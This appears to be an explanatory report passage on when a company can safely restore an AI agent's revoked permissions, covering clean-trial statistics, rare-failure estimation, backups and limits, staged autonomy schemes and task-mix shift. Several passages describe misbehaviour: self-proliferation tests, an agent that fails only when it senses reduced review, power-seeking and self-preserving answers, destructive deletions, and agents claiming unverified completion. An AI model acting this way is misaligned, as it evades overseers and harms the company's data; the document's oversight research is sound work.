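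An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and more than 1% in 11. With 169 attempts, the agent would almost certainly finish the job.

While the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk for an agent that starts over each time, but increases it about 16-fold for one that keeps its progress through four stages. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed attempts if every failure erases progress, and about 16 million if the agent always keeps its progress. A company could therefore reduce the accumulated risk considerably by wiping an agent's working files, saved passwords and notes after each failed or blocked attempt.

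The record in the example is real. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a four-stage task from an evaluation of self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to spread on its own. They started each model at the beginning of each stage, in a state they had prepared.

The calculation assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the prepared situations. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the audit doesn't test it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if one hidden condition affects every stage. Suppose that on 8.8% of days an administrator leaves a master password in a shared folder, and that the agent passes every stage on those days and none on other days. In separate tests on different days, each stage would show a success rate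 of 8.8%. Multiplying the four rates gives the agent about a 6 in 100,000 chance of passing all four stages without a failure, but the real chance is 8.8%, more than 1,400 times higher.

### Searching for rare failures

One reply is that testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. The simplest way is adversarial testing, which means trying to make the agent fail. As with the adaptive audits described earlier, finding a failure is much more informative than finding nothing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such searches can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

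Importance sampling also estimates how often a failure happens. Testers build an altered version of the model that fails much more often, collect its failures, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. Suppose the altered model fails in 50 of 500 runs, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those failures. The 50 failures then count as 0.05, and dividing by 500 runs gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, testers who ran the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

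*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) provides an early benchmark for such methods. Wu and Hilton tested how well each method could estimate the probability that random text would make a very small model choose one particular next token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method had to make its estimate with only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal signals, and both did better than plain sampling.

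Those results depended on adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the benchmark without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the methods that searched for inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero. The best of the older extrapolation methods overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method was generally more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but the older one did better when underestimates were penalized more. An estimate of zero, the most welcome result, may also be the most misleading. A company deciding about a dangerous permission should worry most about underestimates, so it may do better with a method that errs on the high side.

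Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models and to harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. They estimated such rates by altering the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common. This method matched the results of plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

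They also found that small changes of wording could change the rate enormously. When another model rephrased one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too low for them to check by plain sampling, but the higher one is enough to show that a low rate on one wording is little guarantee of a low rate on another. Angell and colleagues did predict the worst rates in a large set of rewordings from a smaller sample. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same request, which makes prediction easier.

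Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) checked the rarest failures so far in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrained copies of two small models to make a chosen event more common, while penalising changes that moved a copy too far from the original. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because its true probability can be calculated accurately. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With GPT-2, the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for these events were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability.

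Accuracy to within a factor of 16 would be good enough for many decisions. If a company needs a rate below one in a million and the estimate is one in a billion, even a much larger error would leave the agent within the limit. But the estimate can be dangerously low if the altered model never fails in one of the ways the agent does. Suppose an agent can destroy a database either by a direct command or through a faulty update script, and that 99% of its failures come from the script. If the altered model has learned to produce only the direct command, nearly every estimate will be about 100 times too low, and the estimates will agree closely with one another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe can't be used to rule out ways of failing that never appeared in their samples.

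Long tasks also create a difficulty because each run's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models multiply. A 1% difference per token becomes a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and an agent may write many thousands of tokens in a single task.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model. The method starts many answers with the original model, pauses them partway and groups them by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies the answers in small, risky groups and drops some from large, harmless ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. For example, ten risky answers out of 1,000 carry 1% of the weight. If the method continues them as 500 copies and 25 end in harm, that group adds 25/500 of 1%, or one in 2,000,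 to the estimated rate of harm.

Such estimates are correct on average, however badly the method groups the answers. But a single estimate can be far too low, because poor grouping may drop the few answers that would have ended in harm. Testers can reuse the same samples if they later change their definition of a failure, whereas with importance sampling they may need to build a new altered model.

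### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues instead forecast the worst case among many queries from the worst cases in a smaller set. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert the ten highest probabilities *p* to scores −ln(−ln *p*) and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the worst case in a much larger set. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

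In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But a few errors were very large, so the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

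Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts had an average error of five percentage points, but multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does with real tools. In all their tests, the small and large sets of queries came from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for differences between an agent's trials and the work it may get after regaining a permission.

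*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this field as in its infancy. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on short texts and single answers, but the company's agent carries out long tasks with tools. For now, the company can use such methods to find reasons to withhold a permission, because a high estimate or an actual failure is useful even if the method is imperfect. A low estimate is reliable only if the search for failures was thorough.

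### Making the harm smaller

The company would do better to limit the harm a failure can cause, so that it doesn't need such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear industry guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If a plant needed a lower risk, its designers had to add a separate safety system.

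For the company, the separate system could be a set of backups that the agent can't reach. Suppose 299 clean trials have shown that the agent wrongly deletes a database on at most 1% of tasks, and 2,995 successful drills have shown that restoring a backup fails at most once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are independent, the company permanently loses a database on at most one task in 100,000. Showing this by testing the agent alone would take about 300,000 clean trials, compared with fewer than 3,300 trials and drills here. (Because each of the two limits could be wrong 5% of the time, confidence in the combined limit is only 90%.)

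Independence is again the weak point, but here the company can improve it. If the agent has a password that also opens the backups, one mistake could destroy both copies, however well the drills went. Keeping the backups on a separate system that the agent has no password for gives the company a concrete reason to expect that the agent's mistakes won't affect them. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation, with simple safety functions kept apart from the complicated program they protect.

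A delay can have a similar effect. If the agent can only mark a database for deletion and the system waits 30 days before erasing it, people have time to notice a mistake. The company can then treat marking as an ordinary permission with a tolerance of perhaps 1%, and allow only people to erase a database immediately.

Where the company can't undo a harm, it may still be able to limit its size. For example, it could limit an agent to $100 per payment. It should also limit the total, since many small losses can add up to a large one. At the 1% tolerance, an agent that makes 5,200 payments a year could make 52 wrong ones and lose $5,200, which many companies could accept. An agent with no limit might lose far more before anyone noticed.

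Once an agent has published a company's source code or its customers' medical records, nobody can take them back, and a single message may be enough to publish them. To guard against such harms, the company can keep the secret material out of the agent's reach or withhold permission to publish.

### The cost of never restoring a permission

Permanently withholding a permission wastes little time if the agent rarely needs it. Suppose that approving an action takes one minute and that a failure would destroy a million minutes of work, or about eight years of one person's time. By the break-even calculation used earlier, running unattended saves time only if the agent fails on fewer than one task in a million. Showing that takes about three million clean trials. If a person needs a minute to check each trial, the test takes three times as much time as the failure would destroy, and the company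 recovers that time only after about three million more tasks. Automatic checks would shorten the test, but few companies perform an action such as deleting a database three million times.

Refusing too many permissions creates its own risk. Under Taneja and Weber's permission gate, an agent can never earn permission to take 13 of the 33 classes of action unattended, because their severity is above a fixed threshold. Taneja and Weber warn that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action, which leaves them less safe than if they had never installed it. A company should therefore keep its list of permanent refusals short and include reversible actions only if undoing them would be very expensive.

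The benefit of withholding authority also depends on what replaces it. If reviewers stop only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, requiring approval removes less than a seventh of the risk. A quick approval prompt isn't enough for the few actions that could ruin the company, so it might require two people to approve them separately, or have a person carry them out without the agent.

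People also make mistakes, and companies don't require a database administrator to complete three million clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to be quite prone to failure, so a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. If the company's staff destroy a database once in 10,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 100,000, refusing the agent authority would cause more losses than it prevented. The company would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the agent is at least as good as its staff, which is difficult but possible with automated tests.

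This is the strongest argument against a permanent refusal, and it applies where the company has measured how often its staff fail and the agent would do the same amount of the same work. Often the agent would do far more. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per deletion as a person, but carries out 100 times as many deletions, will wrongly delete ten times as many databases. Copies of an agent also share faults, so a situation that misleads one may mislead all of them on the same day, while different administrators are less likely to make the same mistake at once.

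A permanent refusal should therefore apply to a permission only under its current safeguards. The company has good reason to reconsider if it adds backups, a delay or a spending limit, or if it learns that its staff fail more often than it had thought. Another thousand clean trials would not be a good reason, because they add little to what the company knows about a one-in-a-million failure.

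## Restoring authority in stages

A company that is willing to restore a permission can do so in stages. It can let the agent run harmless commands alone, keep requiring approval for the rest, and drop that requirement for more commands as the agent's record grows. Each stage then needs only as much evidence as its potential harm warrants. A badly flawed agent will probably fail at an early stage, when someone can still repair the damage.

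### A rule from the production line

Factories have used numerical rules of this kind for decades. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan that the engineer Harold Dodge published in 1943 for checking products as they come off a production line. The inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row are free of defects, and then checks only a fraction *f* of the items that follow. When the inspector finds a defect, he or she goes back to checking every item until another *i* in a row are free of defects.

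The company could treat its agent's tasks as the items. A reviewer would check every task before it takes effect until 110 in a row are clean, then check one task in ten at random. If the reviewer finds a failure, they would block that task and go back to checking every one.

This plan limits the share of tasks that go wrong without anyone catching them. Write *Q* for the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup>. By the earlier formula for a counter that resets, full review lasts (1 − *Q*)/(*pQ*) tasks on average. Sampling then lasts 1/(*fp*) tasks on average, and a share 1 − *f* of those go unchecked. Dividing the unchecked tasks by the length of the whole cycle gives the share of all tasks that nobody checks:

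(1 − *f*)*Q* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*Q*).

Multiplying this by *p* gives the rate of uncaught failures.

| Agent's failure rate | Tasks the reviewer checks | Uncaught failures, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 1 in 50 | 51% | 0.99% |
| 1 in 20 | 97% | 0.15% |

A bad agent spends nearly all its time under full review, and a good one rarely fails. Uncaught failures are most frequent with an agent in between, which fails about once in 50 tasks, but even then they stay just under 1% of tasks. A run of 110 clean tasks is enough here because the checks never stop. It would not satisfy the company's fixed plan, because it leaves failure rates of up to 2.7% possible. The company could also shorten the run by checking more afterwards. It would need 71 clean tasks if the reviewer then checks one in five, and 28 if the reviewer checks half.

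The plan suits failures that someone can undo, because checking one task in ten misses, on average, nine failures for each one that sends the agent back to full review.

The calculation also assumes that the failure probability stays constant and that results are independent, which inspectors call statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, derived limits for variants of Dodge's plan without that assumption. For the plan itself, the worst case is a process that never fails under full inspection and always fails under sampling. An agent that could tell when a person was checking everything might behave this way. In each cycle, the company's agent would complete 110 clean tasks and then fail ten times on average before the reviewer noticed. Nine of those 120 tasks, or 7.5%, would be uncaught failures. Keeping that figure to 1% would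 require a run of 890 clean tasks instead of 110.

### Switching rules for batches

ISO 2859-1 is an international standard for inspecting products that come in batches, or lots. According to the third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), its switching rules are meant to protect the buyer automatically when quality falls and to offer the producer cheaper inspection when quality stays good. The standard also covers maintenance operations, records and administrative procedures, so it could reasonably cover an agent's tasks. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the moves between levels.

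| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive lots pass |
| Tightened to no further inspection | 5 lots fail while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 lot fails |

Suppose each week's 100 tasks form a lot. The reviewer checks 20 tasks under normal inspection and 32 under tightened inspection, and the lot fails if any checked task went wrong. These sample sizes and results are invented.

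| Week | Level | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Pass | None |
| 2 | Normal | Fail | None yet |
| 3 | Normal | Pass | None |
| 4 | Normal | Fail | Second failure in four weeks, so tightened inspection begins |
| 5–6 | Tightened | Pass | Two passes in a row |
| 7 | Tightened | Fail | The run returns to zero, with one of the five permitted failures used |
| 8–12 | Tightened | Pass | Five passes in a row, so normal inspection returns |

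Five passes in a row mean little unless we know how many tasks were checked. The five passes at the end include 160 checks with no failures. An agent that fails on one task in 50 would have a 4% chance of doing that. If the reviewer checked only five tasks a week, the same agent would have a 60% chance of passing five weeks in a row.

The rule that ends inspection limits how often an unreliable agent can try again. An agent that fails on one task in 50 has an 18% chance of returning to normal inspection before its fifth failed lot, while one that fails once in 1,000 tasks is almost certain to return. The older American rules in SQC Online's *Switching Between Normal, Reduced, and Tightened Inspection (Military Standard 105E, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4)* end inspection once five consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection. Read literally, that rule allows only one attempt, which lowers the chance of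 returning to 4% for the first agent and 85% for the second.

The 2026 edition adds a level at which inspectors skip randomly chosen lots, and gives guidance on how producers and products should qualify for it. Under this edition, inspectors should also apply the rules separately to each production process. A company that has rewritten its agent's instructions would have good reason to treat the revised agent as a new process and restart the count.

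### Shadow operation and the way back

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots that also fits software agents, sets out the most complete procedure for restoring an AI system's authority. A suspended system begins in shadow operation, where it proposes actions that take effect only if a person confirms them. It then enters a supervised trial, with full human oversight for a set time and a set list of tasks. Auditors must then find the root cause of the failure and confirm the repair. If the operator had revoked the system's authority entirely, the system must also pass its full certification again. Confirmed breaches of a limit reduce authority automatically, but only people can expand it.

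Eide and Holt take a middle position on whether an old failure should count. After recertification, earlier bad scores no longer count against the system, but the confirmed failure becomes a compulsory scenario in the new tests. In the company's case, testers would ask every later version of the agent to clear out old build files.

They also explain why a suspended system needs a way to regain authority. Operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide failures. A system that can only lose authority will also eventually lose all of it to false alarms. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, a perfect system has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 5,000 checks. Eide and Holt would therefore set a single bad score aside until a second one, or an investigation, confirms it. The company wouldn't need to wait for a second deletion, since comparing the files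 is enough to confirm the first.

Taking authority away can itself cause harm. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. A software agent halfway through moving a database poses a similar problem, so a demotion should let it reach a safe stopping point unless continuing is more dangerous than stopping.

*ARC-2* doesn't specify how many shadow actions to require or how long the trial period should last. Eide and Holt have not tested the pathway and say they lack the operating data to set thresholds.

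The company's agent is already close to shadow operation, because a person must approve every shell command. If the company records and judges each proposal, ordinary work can serve as trials with little extra work. But approval alone is weak evidence that a command is safe. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, 299 approvals in a row support an upper bound of about 7.3% on the rate of dangerous commands. Running each command on a copy of the file system first, and comparing the files, would catch many failures that a tired reviewer misses.

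In a stricter form of shadow operation, a person does all the work and the agent's proposals never take effect. This is safe even when reviewers are careless, but it works badly for long tasks. If the person takes a different first step from the one the agent proposed, the agent's plan for the second step no longer fits the situation, and nobody can tell how the plan would have turned out.

### What moves an agent up

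Other proposals specify the evidence for promotion in more detail. Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* demotes an agent automatically but requires a person to authorise any promotion or restoration. For promotion, the share of the agent's outputs that people correct must also be below a threshold and lower than it was three review windows earlier. If the operator has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also reach the required score.

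The first condition requires improvement, so the rule as written would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in either window. It also favours agents with more room to improve. With windows of 50 outputs, an agent that steadily needs corrections on 1% of them meets the condition 27% of the time, while one that needs them on 5% meets it 41% of the time. The threshold may still prevent the worse agent's promotion, but Weber and Taneja don't give a value for it or for the length of a window. It would be simpler to drop the improvement condition for any agent already below the threshold.

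Weber and Taneja, who proposed the counts of clean approvals for Pheo's permission gate, also ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. The pilot used another model to judge the quality of the agent's answers and did not test promotion or restoration.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* requires evidence that is both valid and applicable to current conditions. A test result may remain valid but stop applying when the agent or its surroundings change. The agent can't judge its own evidence or raise its own limits. The paper suggests that demotion may reasonably be faster than promotion and that cooling-off periods can stop an agent from moving back and forth between levels of authority. It doesn't propose a length for these periods.

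Its experiments used a simulated trading system. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the system cut the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew its permission to trade live. It restored both when the market returned to those conditions. This shows that the software can lower and restore authority, but the agent did not earn it back through clean trials, and the experiments did not test staged promotion. In another experiment, the system rejected an order that it had approved before a demotion but that had not yet gone through. The company should likewise cancel any queued commands when it withdraws a permission.

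*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, gives the most specific numbers. An agent receives a score from 0 to 100 over a window of its last 50 actions, based on accuracy, safety and three other measures. The top tier, with full access, begins at 91, but an agent must stay at or above 96 for an entire window to enter it. It drops out at 91, or immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum.

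Even on the strictest reading, this promotion depends on about 100 actions, 50 to produce the first score and 50 more to maintain it. An agent that completed all 100 without failing could still have a failure rate of 3%, which is far too high for full access. AWS, which sells the platform the design runs on, offers the numbers as a starting template and doesn't derive them or report testing them.

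A good score also depends on someone having checked the work. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. If the same share of 299 apparently clean tasks had gone unchecked, the company would have only 229 trials, and its upper bound would be 1.3% instead of 1%. Khan and Kumar K S propose five levels of autonomy with automatic demotion. For the level at which several agents build on one another's work, they suggest that proof should back at least 95% of the tasks an agent reports as complete. In their sessions, the figure was 42%.

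| Proposal | Evidence that moves an agent up | Numbers | Test of restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eide and Holt | Shadow operation, supervised trials and an audit, plus recertification after revocation | None | None |
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate, plus human authorisation | A three-window comparison, but no window length or threshold | None |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Valid and applicable evidence that satisfies the operator's policy | None | Recovery when market conditions returned, but not after clean trials |
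| AWS | A high score throughout a window of 50 actions | Yes, without a derivation | None reported |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Proof that completed work was checked | Proposed targets | None |

### Stages for the company's agent

The company can fill this gap with the counts it already has for 95% confidence. Each count supports a limit on the agent's failure rate, and the company can match that limit to actions whose failures it could tolerate at that rate.

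| Clean trials in a row | Upper bound on failure rate | Time at 100 tasks a week | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Nothing, but it may propose commands for a person to confirm |
| 59 | 5% | 3 working days | Read files, run tests and change files in a scratch folder |
| 299 | 1% | 3 weeks | Run ordinary shell commands, including deletions in folders with backups |
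| 2,995 | 0.1% | 30 weeks | Delete files on shared drives, where restoring them would interrupt many people's work |

The agent would never gain permission to erase a customer database permanently.

Trials can carry over from one stage to the next as long as nobody changes the agent and a person or program judges every task. Even with three stages, the chance of any wrong promotion on a single climb is at most 5%. For an agent that fails on 2% of tasks, the first promotion is correct, because 2% is within the 5% limit. The first wrong promotion would come at 299 trials, which this agent reaches only 0.2% of the time. The third stage doesn't raise that chance, because the agent has to pass the second to reach it. The same reasoning applies to any failure rate.

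If the company detects every failure and demotes the agent at once, each promotion leads to at most one unsupervised failure. The stage determines how bad that failure can be. A single decision after 299 trials has the same statistical error rate, but people must approve harmless commands for three weeks, and then the agent regains all its authority on the same day.

### Actions that early stages leave out

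An agent could pass the first stages without doing anything dangerous. If, as in the earlier example, only 10% of its tasks involve deletion, a run of 299 clean tasks contains about 30 deletions, too few to rule out a 9.5% failure rate on deletions. This may be acceptable if the company's 1% limit applies to all tasks together and other tasks never go wrong. If the company wants at most 1% of deletions to fail, it needs 299 clean deletions, which would take 30 weeks of ordinary work, while 2,995 clean deletions would take almost six years.

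The company can get this evidence sooner by letting the agent practise actions it may not yet take alone. While the agent runs tests unattended, it can still propose deletions for a person to confirm, and testers can give it many more deletion tasks in a sandbox. AWS suggests mixing test cases with known answers into live work, which would also let the company include risky requests that rarely come up. The company should base each permission on trials of the actions it allows.

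Some risks appear only in real use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* gives the example of practice trading, which can show that an agent obeys its limits but can't fully show how it copes when its own orders move the market. The paper proposes that an agent that succeeds in a sandbox should next take small, closely watched actions in the real setting. For the company, that could mean allowing deletions in one folder with a fresh backup. More supervised trials can't settle whether an agent that behaves well under supervision also behaves well alone.

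### Arbitrary thresholds

Many of these thresholds are arguably guesses. AWS doesn't explain why 50 actions are enough, and no survey or experiment supports the company's own choice of 5% for scratch files. In the experiments in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, the choice of thresholds changed what the trading agent was allowed to do. Given identical evidence about the agent, a cautious policy set a $1,000 limit and stopped live trading, while another set a $5,000 limit and let it continue.

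Testing can't determine the tolerance, so the company must choose it, based on approval and repair times as before, and then calculate the number of trials from it. A mistaken threshold also does less harm when authority is restored in stages than in a single decision, provided that checks continue and people can repair the failures. If a 5% limit on scratch files turns out to be too lenient, the company loses some scratch files and can tighten the limit before the agent reaches anything valuable. The company has no such chance to learn when it sets a threshold for an irreversible action.

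### Moving back and forth

Strict demotion rules can make an acceptable agent change levels often. An agent that fails on one task in 100 is well within the 5% limit for the first stage. On average, it works alone for 100 tasks before it fails, then needs about 81 tasks under review to complete another 59 in a row without failing. It would lose and regain the permission roughly every two weeks, and staff might lose track of what it is allowed to do.

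The proposals deal with this by setting different conditions for promotion and demotion. AWS leaves five points between the two thresholds, Weber and Taneja demote on a rate of corrections instead of a single one, and ISO's rules require two failed lots to tighten inspection but five good ones to relax it. The company could demote its agent only when a second failure comes within 50 tasks of the previous one. The agent that fails once in 100 tasks would then keep the permission for about 353 tasks on average instead of 100. One that fails on a tenth of its tasks would lose it after about 20 tasks instead of ten. This rule allows at least one extra failure before each demotion, so it makes sense only where failures are easy to undo.

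Some movement is useful, because it limits how much work a bad agent does alone. If the first failure always brings the agent back to full review, and it needs *n* clean trials to return, the share of its tasks that it does unattended in the long run is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is also its chance of passing the test once. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks would therefore do only about 5% of its work alone, even with unlimited attempts at the run of 59. This is a much better result than under a fixed plan that allows unlimited retests and then stops checking, where the same agent eventually gets the permission for good.

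A cooling-off period would slow the cycle further, but the company would learn nothing about the agent during the wait unless the agent kept working under review. A limit on how many times the agent can regain authority is more useful. ISO's rules stop inspection after five failed lots, and the company could similarly send its agent back to the engineers after a third demotion instead of starting another count.

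## Whether the trials represent the agent's real work

The company's 299 clean trials support a 1% limit on the agent's failure rate only if testers drew the tasks independently from its operational profile, the mix of tasks it will meet in real use. This is hard to do because testers may pick tasks that are easy to set up and check, and may rerun old tasks because that takes less work than writing new ones. Either habit can let an agent pass every trial while its real failure rate is well above 1%.

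### When the mix of tasks changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the tasks or conditions of the trials and those of real use. The simplest case is a change in how often each kind of task comes up. Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how much such a change weakens the evidence from trials without failures in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016). They wrote about systems that shut down nuclear reactors, for which engineers can list the kinds of emergency but can't be sure how often each will occur.

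Suppose that testers ran *n<sub>i</sub>* clean trials of one kind of task, that this kind makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of real work, and that the agent fails on it with an unknown probability *q<sub>i</sub>*. The chance of the whole clean record is then

(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …,

and the failure rate in real use is *w*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + …. Bishop and Povyakalo consider every set of failure probabilities that would give the clean record at least a 5% chance. The highest real failure rate among them is the 95% upper bound.

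In the worst case, the failures usually all belong to one kind of task, the one with the fewest trials relative to its share of real work. If testers ran at least three clean trials of that kind, the bound is at most

(*w<sub>i</sub>* / *n<sub>i</sub>*) × ln(1/0.05), or about 3*w<sub>i</sub>* / *n<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose 30 of the company's 299 trials were risky tasks, such as deletions, and the other 269 were ordinary. If half of the agent's real tasks are risky, the bound is approximately 3 × 0.5/30, or 5%. The exact calculation, 0.5 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup>), gives 4.8%. If the real tasks had the same mix as the trials, the same clean record would support a bound of 1%.

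| Risky tasks as a share of real work | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 10% (as in the trials) | 1.0% |
| 25% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

The bound rises slightly even if the agent gets no risky tasks, because the calculation doesn't assume that ordinary tasks are safer. Any change in the mix of tasks gives some kind of task a larger share than it had in the trials.

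Restoring the permission could itself change the mix of tasks the agent receives, because staff who no longer have to approve each deletion may well assign it more deletions. The company should therefore test the agent on the work it expects to assign after restoring the permission, which may differ from the work the agent does while a person approves every command.

The remedy is to run more trials of the kinds of task that might become common. With 149 clean trials of risky tasks instead of 30, the company could support its 1% limit even if half the real tasks were risky. In general, if a kind of task might make up a larger share of real work than of the trials, the number of extra trials it needs is the total number of trials multiplied by the difference between the two shares. Here that is 299 × 0.4, or about 120.

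In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 clean tests support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only six of those tests covered one of the five kinds of demand. If that kind's share of real demands rose from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound would rise to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind would reduce the worst case to 0.22%, and adding 300 of every kind would restore the original 0.1% as long as no kind's share rose by more than ten percentage points. A company that knew nothing about its agent's future work would need 299 clean trials of every kind.

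### Kinds of task that the trials left out

If the trials leave out one kind of task, a clean record is equally likely whether the agent always succeeds or always fails at that kind. The trials therefore put no limit on its failure rate on those tasks.

Suppose that 5% of real tasks involve moving files to cloud storage, and none of the trials covered them. The agent could fail on every one of these tasks, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 6% (the whole 5%, plus 1% of the rest). Thousands more trials of other tasks would never bring the bound below 5%, but five clean trials of cloud storage would lower it to 2.3%, and 15 would lower it to just under 1%.

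It is hard to know which kinds of task the trials left out. The company could sort a random sample of its logged tasks into the kinds it has tested and count how many fit none of them. If 3% don't fit, its upper bound on the agent's failure rate must be at least 3%.

The method also assumes that each kind of task is as difficult in the trials as in real use. That assumption could easily fail for deletions, since a test folder may be tidy while the company's real folders contain shortcuts to other drives and ten years of inconsistent names. Adjusting for the mix of tasks does not correct this. Testers can reduce the problem by copying real folders instead of inventing them.

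### Repeating the same scenarios

Testers could also reach 300 trials by running each of 30 scenarios ten times. Repeating a scenario adds some evidence, because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. But an agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, so ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence than one run of each of ten scenarios.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty in an agent's average score over *n* scenarios with *T* runs each:

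*σ<sub>b</sub>*² / *n* + *σ<sub>w</sub>*² / (*nT*).

Here *σ<sub>b</sub>*² is the variance between scenarios and *σ<sub>w</sub>*² is the variance between runs of the same scenario. The within-scenario correlation *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, *σ<sub>b</sub>*² / (*σ<sub>b</sub>*² + *σ<sub>w</sub>*²). It follows that the *nT* trials are worth about as much as

*nT* / (1 + (*T* − 1)*ρ*)

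independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the company's 300 trials are worth 300/5.5, or about 55. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5.3% instead of 1%.

This is an approximation, because the formula describes the spread of an average, not the chance of a clean record. A model in which the scenarios' failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation gives a bound of 3.4%. If the agent always fails on some scenarios and never on the others, the repeats add nothing, and the bound from the 30 scenarios is 9.5%. The company can't tell from its clean trials which figure is right, because without failures there is no variation to measure. It could use 9.5% to be safe, or write more scenarios.

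Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 among repeated runs of the same task when agents worked on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. They consider a high correlation desirable because it means the agent is consistent, but it also means that repeating a task gives a company counting clean trials almost no new evidence. They also show that spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks always gives a more precise average. In their example, running 100 tasks four times each gives a 68% smaller standard error than running ten tasks 40 times each.

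*New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, between an AI system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The company could learn exactly how the agent performs on its 30 scenarios by repeating them endlessly, but it wants to know how the agent performs on tasks it hasn't written scenarios for.

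### How much agents vary from run to run

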